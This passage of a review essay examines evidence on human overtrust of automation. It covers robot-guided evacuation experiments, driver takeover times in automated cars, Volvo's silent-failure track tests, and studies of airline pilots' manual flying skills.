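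They judge success by whether the people in charge can still control the outcome and reach their goals. They count broken sensors and motors as automation failures, even though an engineer might call these separate parts, because operators lose the same function either way. On that view, a valve that the automation is supposed to move might also count as part of the automation, which would bring the nuclear study closer to a proper test. Wickens and colleagues' narrower definition has the advantage of isolating one cause. If only the guide fails, any decline in performance comes from having depended on it.

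The experiments behind the meta-analysis measured performance after a complete breakdown, when people did the whole task by hand. Real failures are often more complicated. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss MCAS, a system on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. The original version did this repeatedly, for 8.5 seconds at a time. Boeing's designers expected pilots to recognise the problem and follow an existing checklist, but the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off many other alarms, which the pilots were already busy diagnosing. It is hard to say whether more automation would have the same effect when the machine keeps acting on false information.

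### Following a robot out of a building

People can also depend too much on a machine by following its instructions. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested this in 2016 in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the 42 volunteers were mostly college students who did not know the study's real purpose. Each followed a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot, and for some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

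Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

Everyone in the two main groups followed the robot. According to Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 13 of these people had seen it guide them efficiently and 13 had seen it make mistakes. The team then tried smaller groups in which the robot broke down on the way, could not move, or gave plainly bad directions during the emergency. Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 people, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who didn't follow it must therefore have been among the 16 people in the smaller groups.

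All 13 people following the robot is a striking result, but the sample is small. If one person in five would normally ignore a robot that had made such mistakes, 13 in a row would follow it by chance about 5% of the time. And since every group had a robot, the experiment did not measure how many people would have chosen the back exit without one. Wagner notes that people usually leave a building through the door they came in by, which suggests that few would. But that route was full of smoke, so choosing the back exit was not obviously foolish.

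The researchers suggested that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure. Wagner also thought that people overestimate what robots know, which would be overtrust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers raised. The participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Students may also trust technology more than other people do.

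Some of the data favour these less alarming explanations. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their ratings of confusion did change. Few noticed the exit sign, because they were looking at the robot, so most did not really choose between the two. Some people followed directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. They may have been extremely obedient, or they may have thought the fire was part of the study. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, acknowledges that staging a convincing emergency is difficult when people know they are in an experiment.

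One way around this is to study people who don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner describes a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students, who had recently received a security warning, to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. This is hard to explain by a belief that the situation was staged, but the students may have let the robot in out of politeness.

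In earlier studies on a computer screen, people tended not to trust a robot that had already made mistakes. An apology or promise from the robot could restore their trust, but only if it came at the right time. Wagner reports that about 23% trusted the robot when it gave one soon after the mistake, compared with about 70% when it did so just before they had to choose an exit. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) mentions other simulations in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. People may be more willing to follow a robot in a real building because real smoke makes them more obedient, or because they feel more social pressure when standing in front of it.

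In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) repeated the surprise alarm with a larger sample of 112 people, some alone and some in groups. About 95% followed the robot's guidance when it offered to lead them to a more distant and less familiar exit. This makes it much less likely that the high rate in 2016 was a chance result from a small sample. The researchers do not report that the robot made mistakes beforehand, so the study does not replicate the more worrying finding that people ignore a robot's bad record.

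*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) bears more directly on that finding, though it involved no emergency. Participants watched robots carry out bathing and feeding tasks with deliberate errors. In the bathing task, younger adults' trust fell when the errors began, then returned to its earlier level even though the errors continued. Participants could not correct the robot, so the study measured their attitudes rather than their reliance. If they had decided that the errors were harmless, their recovered trust may have been justified.

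### Short sessions and rare failures

Skill loss takes longer to develop than any of these sessions lasted. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults do the flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, hand over one task to the computer for ten minutes, and then take it back. A comparison group of six others never had a task automated. Over four rounds, the researchers found no lasting drop in performance after the return to manual control. This is weak evidence about people who have used a machine for years, because the participants had practised by hand only minutes before. The researchers wrote that the result might not hold for longer periods of automation.

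Novices also differ from working operators in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Students have little to lose by missing a fault on a screen, and have not learned which faults are likely or what they look like. Professionals know this, but may also have worked for years with machines that were right. The experiments with novices cannot separate these influences, and the few with professionals have produced conflicting results.

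The rate of failure is a harder problem. Even the better of the two steady monitors in the 1992 report missed a fault every five minutes on average. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit performance with a monitor that is 99% reliable or better, but they did not test one. A machine that fails once in 1,000 hours fails 12,000 times less often than the better 1992 monitor. To observe 30 of its failures, researchers would need 30,000 hours of supervision, or 15,000 volunteers for two hours each. In practice they must raise the failure rate or stage one failure for each person. If they stage one, they measure the reaction of someone who has used the machine for only an hour or two.

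## Experiments on drivers taking back control

Driving researchers usually stage one or a few failures for each participant. The driver has a limited time to take over, called the time budget, which runs from the first warning or visible sign of a problem to the moment when the car would hit something or stop driving itself. Researchers record what the driver does in that time and how well the driver controls the car afterwards.

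### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading on their phone when their Level 3 car signals them to take over. They have to notice the signal, look up, put down the phone, and move both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Meanwhile, they have to work out what is happening on the road and decide whether to brake, steer or do both. After acting, they still have to steady the car's speed and position in its lane.

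*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists separate measures for when the driver's gaze responds, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver intervenes. Studies most often report the last, called the takeover time. It runs from the request to take over, or from the start of the critical event if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

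A short takeover time doesn't show that the driver understood the situation, because a startled driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is wrong. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers generally take this to be when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10%. The review cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly differed between situations, so much of the difference between easy and hard takeovers probably comes from understanding the scene and choosing what to do.

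*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment that fits this explanation. Participants took over because of either a pedestrian or a crash on the road ahead, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crash did, and the extra tasks had less effect than the type of hazard on how people controlled the car. Unlike a crashed car, a pedestrian may stop or turn back, so the driver has to keep revising the plan.

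The last step, stabilising the car, can continue for many seconds after the takeover time ends. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite a study on public roads in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before their visual attention to the road ahead returned to its level in normal manual driving. A driver may have the car under control well before watching the road as usual again.

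In a silent failure, the driver gets no request to take over, and a driver who expects the car to brake may see a stopped vehicle in good time and still wait. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, point out that most of the evidence on critical situations comes from automation that alerts the driver. They use "silent failure" only for a system that isn't working as intended, and treat an obstacle that the manual says the car can't detect as a known limitation, though the driver gets no warning in either case.

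### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies reported average takeover times for 520 groups or conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, people who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average.

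The 2.72-second figure therefore depends partly on how researchers set up their experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future research distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Someone who takes ten seconds when the car allows a minute might take over in two if necessary.

Comparisons within the same study are more informative because only one condition changes. The table gives the average differences Zhang and colleagues found. Each of the last three rows is based on five or fewer studies.

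| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Driver uses a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Car issues a request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Driver does a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request by sound instead of by a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
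| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |

Holding a device delays takeover far more than looking at a fixed screen does, presumably because the driver has to put the device down. In a statistical model that considered the conditions together, tasks that only involved listening or thinking had no significant effect on takeover time. The analysis also showed no consistent effect of age.

When researchers compared drivers with and without a takeover request within one study, those who received a request took back control more than half a second faster. Comparisons between different studies can mislead. Across all 520 conditions, drivers took 2.75 seconds on average with a request and 2.40 seconds without one, but the studies without a request mostly concerned Level 2 automation, where participants had to watch the road anyway.

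Average takeover times also obscure the slowest and unresponsive drivers, who matter most for safety. A driver who hits the obstacle without reacting has no takeover time, so a study can report a good average even if some drivers never responded. Liang and colleagues note that a few of the drivers who do respond take much longer than the rest, and they warn against designing for the mean. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions with a longer average, with a correlation of 0.82. Holding a phone may therefore delay the slowest drivers by more than 1.33 seconds.

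### What a second costs at 70 mph

At 70 mph a car travels 31.3 metres per second. Suppose there is a stopped car ahead and the driver brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *a* the deceleration, the distance needed to stop is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*).

The braking distance is about 70 metres however quickly the driver responds. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds travels 47 metres before braking and needs about 117 metres to stop. A driver who responds in 3 seconds travels 94 metres before braking and needs about 164 metres. If the slower driver has only 117 metres, the car will hit the stopped car at about 57 mph. Using a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the response time, and the car travels about 42 metres further before braking.

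The same calculation shows why a driver may take over within the time budget and still hit the obstacle. At 70 mph, a driver who needs 3 seconds to respond travels 164 metres before stopping. A car at a constant 70 mph covers that distance in 5.2 seconds, so the driver needs a budget of at least 5.2 seconds, with 3 seconds for responding and 2.2 for the braking distance. Steering around the obstacle may take less room, but only if the next lane is free and the driver has had time to check it.

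### How much warning to give

Many experiments have used short time budgets. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies in which the most common budgets were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. By the calculation above, a driver at 70 mph who had 4 seconds and could only brake would have to start braking within 1.8 seconds. These experiments are closer to emergencies than to the handovers of 10 to 30 seconds that researchers usually discuss for Level 3 cars. Another early review judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. A third considered 10 seconds adequate but warned that the driver and the situation both matter.

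Giving drivers more time improves takeovers up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little time take over quickly but tend to overreact, while drivers with more time have steadier control and fewer accidents. A driver who takes longer to take over may have used the extra seconds to look around before acting, so a longer takeover time is not necessarily a bad sign.

Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and outcomes as an inverted U. Outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. They cite two studies in which a very long budget brought no significant further gain in safety, and a concern that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The claim that ever longer warnings add little seems better supported than the claim that they do harm. The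 curve is also qualitative, so designers can't use it to determine where the peak lies.

The best time budget also depends on traffic. In one experiment listed in the review, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added at most 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Older drivers were no slower than younger ones in that experiment, but in another, where people were reading, older drivers averaged 4.33 seconds and younger drivers 3.61. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a buffer. That prediction would have to come before the driver responds and be accurate for slow drivers in particular.

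### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A longer time budget helps only if the car detects that the driver needs to take over. A Level 2 car may not, so the safeguard is a driver who is already watching. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo Cars tested how well this works in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, which reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, they staged a failure with no warning.

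According to Pipkorn and colleagues, who later analysed the videos of those 76 drivers, the participants sat at the wheel of a real Volvo and supervised what they believed was automation. A safety driver in the back seat was actually driving, a method researchers call Wizard of Oz. For 30 minutes the car followed another vehicle around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h without a mistake. Then the lead vehicle swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag. The test car did not brake or warn the driver.

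The researchers had told all 76 participants to supervise continuously and to intervene when needed, giving examples such as objects in the lane. Sixty of them also had classroom training. Anyone who looked away repeatedly or for a long time received a reminder. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder if they took them off for five seconds.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands where they should be. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

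Drivers could see the object over a crest about 11 seconds ahead, but the lead vehicle then hid it for several seconds. When the lead vehicle pulled out, the test car was about 60 metres from the object. At 70 km/h and with braking at 7 m/s², a driver who only braked would have had to start within about 1.7 seconds to stop in time. But drivers could also steer, and most avoided the object.

The drivers who crashed reacted later at every step that Pipkorn and colleagues timed: the first sign of surprise, hands on the wheel, steering and braking. Some of them never touched the wheel. Asked afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the automation to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. 77% said they had not realised they needed to act or had realised too late. Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers have to see the threat and also understand that they need to act.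 In the terms used here, these drivers overtrusted the car, apparently because they gave more weight to half an hour of faultless driving than to the instructions.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no measurable difference to how they responded. Crash rates were also similar with and without the requirement, but the two groups had 30 and 46 drivers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Drivers were surprised earlier by the stationary car than by the bag, but they did not start steering any sooner.

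Attention still matters. An earlier analysis of the same drives, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Reminders may have made them look back at the road without giving them a reason to think the car needed help.

Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the conflict crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards, so its role is uncertain. Drivers who had just hit a balloon car may have remembered trusting the automation more than they did, because that would explain the collision. Some may also have been relying on the person in the back seat, who could control the car.

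All 76 drivers used automation, so the experiment can't show how many would have hit the object while driving by hand. A recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual and automated driving, using pedestrians and other hazards. Drivers with hands-off automation began to respond to developing hazards significantly later than manual drivers and were closer to a collision when they did. Most manual drivers acted before they had to. The researchers found no convincing difference in how soon people first looked at the hazard, so the delay came between looking and acting, as it did on the Volvo track.

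### A requested takeover at roadworks

In a second track study, the car announced every takeover. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested whether a period of automation makes people drive worse after they take over. The participants were 17 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. Simulator studies had already found this effect, and it sometimes grew with the length of the automated drive. In those studies, drivers typically took over at more than 100 km/h and met a broken-down vehicle shortly afterwards.

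The track had a narrow path between cones, laid out like roadworks. Participants drove through it twice by hand, once for practice and once as a baseline. They also drove through it after 4.5 minutes and after 14 minutes of simulated Level 3 automation, during which they played a game on a tablet. The car then signalled them to take back control by sounding a tone and tightening the seat belt, and gave them six seconds to press two buttons on the wheel. The signal came about 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone, while the vehicle in front still hid the cones.

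Nobody crashed, and all the drivers switched off the automation well before the cones, although one driver once needed more than the six seconds. They began to steer at least as early as they had in the manual run, whether the automated drive had been long or short, but they drove slightly faster and accelerated more strongly. The after-effects were smaller than in the simulator studies, but the researchers could not say whether the real car or the generous timing was responsible.

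The order of the runs may also have helped the drivers. The manual baseline always came first, so they had been through the cones at least twice by the time they took over from the automation, and practice could have hidden a decline in their performance. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a serious problem. If one driver in six would crash in such a situation, a group of 17 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through without a crash.

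The takeover request must have helped, since it told people that they had to drive and when. But the cones called for careful steering, while the obstacle in the earlier experiments called for an emergency manoeuvre, so the difference between 28% and zero doesn't show that takeover requests solve the problem. The two studies are best read as tests of different tasks. People did a planned handover well, but a substantial minority failed to take over successfully when the car gave no sign that they needed to.

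### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. They grouped these five with 40 studies in simulators with moving platforms, and in their statistical model the realism of the simulator had no significant effect on takeover time. The result suggests that the choice of simulator matters little for measuring takeover time, but it is weak evidence that simulators give the same times as real cars.

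Limited direct evidence suggests that drivers respond faster in real cars. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite one on-road study in which drivers responded sooner than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang's mostly simulated studies. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of being in a real car, because the manufacturers' drivers were presumably trained test drivers watching for problems, while many simulator participants were busy with a game or a phone.

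A real car gives the driver a sense of motion that most simulators lack, which affects how people steer and brake. It also carries real danger, so people may watch more closely. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through Dutch traffic jams in a car with simulated Level 3 automation. The car was real, but the assessors sat in the back with a screen in place of a windscreen while someone else drove. They were free to look away but generally kept monitoring the traffic. Ordinary drivers on their way to work have fewer reasons to stay alert than these experts, who were on a short trip and thinking aloud for a researcher beside them.

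An effect measured in a simulator may therefore be a different number of seconds on the road, but its direction should often be the same. In both settings, a driver holding a phone has to put it down, and a sound reaches a driver who isn't looking at the dashboard. Simulators are least informative about how often drivers will be unready, because the experimenter decides what they are doing when the automation fails.

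In the meta-analysis, people took back control a full second faster the second time, which suggests that first-time results overestimate how long experienced drivers take. But the participants had good reason to expect another takeover soon after the first. On the road, drivers may stop expecting one after months of uneventful driving. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a four-week field trial, found that people paid less attention to the road with partial automation than when driving by hand. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 new Tesla users for a month. These drivers learned the sequence of the car's attention reminders and found gaps in which they could do other things.

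## Tests of skill after long use of automation

Takeover experiments are too short to show what years of automation do to a person's skill. "Skill loss" can mean any of three problems. Decay is the decline of a skill someone once had, as when a captain who used to fly precise approaches by hand no longer can. Failure to acquire means that someone never learned the skill because a machine did the job from the start. After-effects are brief periods of clumsiness just after a takeover, when a person has the skill but has not yet readjusted to the task. Pipkorn and colleagues looked for these on a test track.

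Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the pilots at one large airline used the rudder excessively and in repeated cycles after the autopilot disconnected during an approach. If those pilots flew smoothly a minute later, this was an after-effect of using the autopilot. If they continued until landing, their skill may have decayed, or they may never have learned to use the rudder properly. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to know how well the pilots once flew, and would have to let them settle into manual flying before scoring them. The cause matters because an earlier warning could reduce an after-effect but would not help a pilot who never had the skill.

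### Airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill in scanning the instruments and moving the controls. They had become significantly worse at cognitive skills such as remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is and recognising abnormal situations. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether the same difference appears in pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation.

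Researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had an average of 17,844 flight hours. About 73% of those hours were in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. In a simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Sometimes the autopilot flew the arrival. At other times the pilots flew by hand but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the hardest condition, called raw data, they had only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or when the course indicator reached the end of its scale.

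| Phase and type of error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% (0 of 48) | 0% (0 of 48) | 2% (1 of 48) |
| Arrival: speed | 8% (4 of 48) | 23% (11 of 48) | 15% (7 of 48) |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% (1 of 48) | 10% (5 of 48) | 10% (5 of 48) |
| Approach: sideways from the runway line | Not tested | 0% (0 of 16) | 6% (1 of 16) |
| Approach: above or below the glide path | Not tested | 0% (0 of 16) | 13% (2 of 16) |
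| Approach: speed | Not tested | 0% (0 of 48) | 6% (3 of 48) |
| Approach: altitude | Not tested | 0% (0 of 48) | 0% (0 of 48) |
| Missed approach: course | Not tested | 6% (1 of 16) | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Missed approach: speed | Not tested | 6% (2 of 32) | 38% (12 of 32) |
| Missed approach: altitude | Not tested | 0% (0 of 16) | 6% (1 of 16) |

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact, if a little rusty. The only significant difference between conditions was in speed during the missed approach. According to the paper's text, pilots did worse with the flight director, but the counts in its table show that they did much worse without it.

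These figures show that flying from raw data is harder than following a flight director, which would also be true for a pilot fresh from training. They don't measure decay directly, because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. For the same reason, "intact" means only that the pilots made few serious errors.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the flight management computer and its map and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, an older method that requires the pilot to follow the flight's progress and reset the equipment at each waypoint. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". All but one pilot tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But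 seven of the 16 misplaced the point at which to begin the missed approach, six then flew the wrong heading, four did not set the published course for the final approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer dealt with it well. When the pilot's own altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. They included all five pilots who did not check the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who checked them. Nine of the 16 diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, 15 pilots followed the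 false readings until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the rest had between four and 13.

Practice could explain why hand-eye skills held up better than cognitive skills just as well as the type of skill could. Eleven pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, while none practised navigating by beacons. But only two said they practised without the flight director, and the group still made few errors when flying from raw data, except during the missed approach. Mengelkoch's pilots practised nothing for four months, and their hand-eye skills also held up better. Together these results suggest that hand-eye skills do last longer, though a 38% error rate in one phase makes the contrast less clear than in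 the paper's summary.

Casner and colleagues suggested another explanation for the navigation errors, that pilots who stop following along while the computer navigates lose the ability to navigate without it. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. The pilots reported thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 6.9% of the time when flying from raw data. Those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76).

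This is plausible, but the researchers recorded wandering thoughts on the day of the test, not over the preceding years. A pilot who was tired or bored that day might have been more distracted and made more errors without having lost any skill. With 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Long-haul captains and short-haul first officers

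Another simulator study from 2014 compared pilots who had different amounts of practice. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues tested 57 Airbus pilots from a major European airline. They cited the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as a sign of weak manual flying. They chose the pilots at random and had the airline schedule them, because they suspected that the more skilled pilots would volunteer, though two volunteers did replace captains who were ill.

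The 27 captains flew long-haul routes and had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while the 30 first officers flew short-haul routes and had averaged 16.6. Each pilot flew an approach to Munich and had to abandon the landing. Before the second attempt, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilot had to land from raw data. The researchers began scoring only once the pilot had lined up with the runway by hand, which gave the pilot some time to get over any after-effect of the takeover.

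Licensing rules allow a deviation of one dot on the guidance display. Seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) exceeded this limit at least once. This difference is uncertain because only nine pilots exceeded the limit. The groups differed more clearly in accuracy over the whole approach, with the captains' typical error (root mean square deviation) more than twice that of the first officers both sideways and vertically.

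The captains differed from the first officers in other ways too. They were 20 years older on average and had left flight school about 25 years earlier, compared with five for the first officers. They also flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy as the first officers' A320. All the pilots had four simulator sessions a year, but the first officers' last two had reportedly included manual flying, while the captains' had concentrated on operational decisions. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

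*Flying the Needles* (2016) separated rank from type of route by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flight experience or time since flight school. These findings make it hard to attribute the earlier result to the captains' age or rank, although the type of aircraft could still matter.

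Neither study isolates the effect of automation, because short-haul crews also fly highly automated aircraft. Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because the autopilot flies most of the route and partly because long flights mean few landings. A 1995 study by Veillette, described by Haslbeck and colleagues, comes closer to testing automation itself. Veillette found that pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal flight path than pilots used to conventional ones. But the pilots were not randomly assigned to their aircraft, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

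Different standards may explain why Haslbeck and colleagues seem to have found a loss of hand-flying skill that Casner and colleagues did not. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the indicator reached the end of its scale, a much looser limit than one dot. Even so, two of their 16 pilots made a vertical error that large in the raw-data approach. In a sample that small, this is compatible with a quarter of pilots failing the stricter limit. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, and the study compared the same pilots under different conditions, so it can't show how they would have compared with colleagues who had more practice.

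The studies are easier to reconcile if hand-flying becomes less precise without recent practice but seldom fails completely. Haslbeck and colleagues did not test navigation or diagnosis, so their results neither support nor contradict Casner's finding that pilots have more trouble with the thinking tasks.

### What researchers have measured in drivers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how well people drive by hand before and after many months of using automation. Studies that follow drivers over time measure other things. The AAA Foundation (2023), a US road safety research body, trained 30 people who were new to automation to use Level 2 cars and observed them over several weeks, mainly to study workload and how they adapted. The four-week trial in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* measured attention.

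A project on skill decay at Macquarie University in Australia is first trying to find a way to measure it. *Situational Assessment as a Marker of Cognitive Skill Decay* describes ongoing tests of how exposure to complex tasks changes the ability of drivers, pilots and electricity controllers to assess a situation. The researchers hope these tests will provide an objective measure of cognitive skill. The project has also produced *Cross-task cue utilization in uncrewed aerial vehicle operations*, which concerns how drone operators use cues to assess a situation. This work may help researchers measure skill decay in drone pilots, but it is not a before-and-after test of their flying.

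*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment from the Macquarie project in which participants drove about six kilometres in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation travelled further before reacting to hazards, both predictable ones, such as a car with its indicator on, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Yet they rated their own situation awareness higher than the manual drivers rated theirs, which shows that drivers can misjudge how automation affects them. The experiment measured the effect of automation while it is on; it did not measure skill decay either, because six kilometres is far too short for a driver to lose a skill.

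Drivers' own accounts are the main evidence that everyday use erodes skill. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 drivers in Australia by telephone but did not test their driving. Several participants said they had become worse at basic tasks or less confident about them, mostly when parking. One could not imagine parking without the rear-view camera. Another said that when a garage lent them a car without one, his wife could not reverse into a space as she used to.

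Some of these stories describe a misplaced habit more than a lost ability. One driver had come to rely on blind spot warnings and, in a car without them, assumed the lane was clear because no warning came. Another nearly reversed into a pole after forgetting that a son's car had no parking sensors. Both drivers could presumably still look over their shoulders, but they had stopped doing so. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also cite a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle, which found that drivers who had used lane keeping assistance continued to take long glances away from the road after they returned to manual control.

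Cameras and parking sensors only give the driver information, so the interviews are weak evidence about cars that steer themselves. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios suggest that drivers who rely on adaptive cruise control may eventually lose the skill of keeping a safe distance. Their participants reported following more closely and paying less attention with the system on, but that does not show that they had lost the skill.

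Self-reports can also miss real losses of skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Haslbeck and colleagues note that these pilots had rated their own skills higher than their test results showed. Drivers may notice that they can't park, because they hit something or have to try again, but they would find it harder to notice that they spot hazards half a second later than before.

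### Whether the pilot results apply to drivers

Airlines train pilots for years and keep checking them, yet even with four simulator sessions a year, a quarter of the long-haul captains in Munich exceeded the licensing limit. Drivers do not have to retrain or take a test when they start using an automated car, so nobody would catch a similar decline in their skills. Some drivers' skills may have declined without any automation. Haslbeck and colleagues quote a warning from a 1991 study of driving that experienced motorists may no longer have skills they once mastered. A study of automated driving would therefore need a comparison group of manual drivers.

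But most drivers today get far more manual practice than a long-haul captain does. Someone who uses partial automation only on the motorway still steers and brakes by hand in town, perhaps every day. That amount of practice is more like that of the short-haul first officers, who did well. The studies of pilots would become more relevant to drivers if cars drove themselves on most trips and people took over only a few times a month.

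If drivers are like Casner's pilots, their steering and braking should last, since these are well-practised hand-eye skills. Their ability to anticipate what other road users will do may be more likely to fade, because it is closer to the thinking tasks that gave the pilots trouble. The analogy is loose, though, because none of the pilots had recently practised navigating by beacons, while drivers have to anticipate hazards whenever they drive by hand.

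Casner and colleagues warned that their results assume pilots have mastered the skills in the first place. All 16 pilots in their study had trained extensively without an autopilot or flight director. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that pilots who have done a lot of hand-flying in light aircraft often have stronger basic skills when they move to automated cockpits. One of the Australian drivers worried that people who learn to drive with assistance would never find out what to do without it. The interviews didn't test this, and studies of experienced pilots can't show whether it is right.

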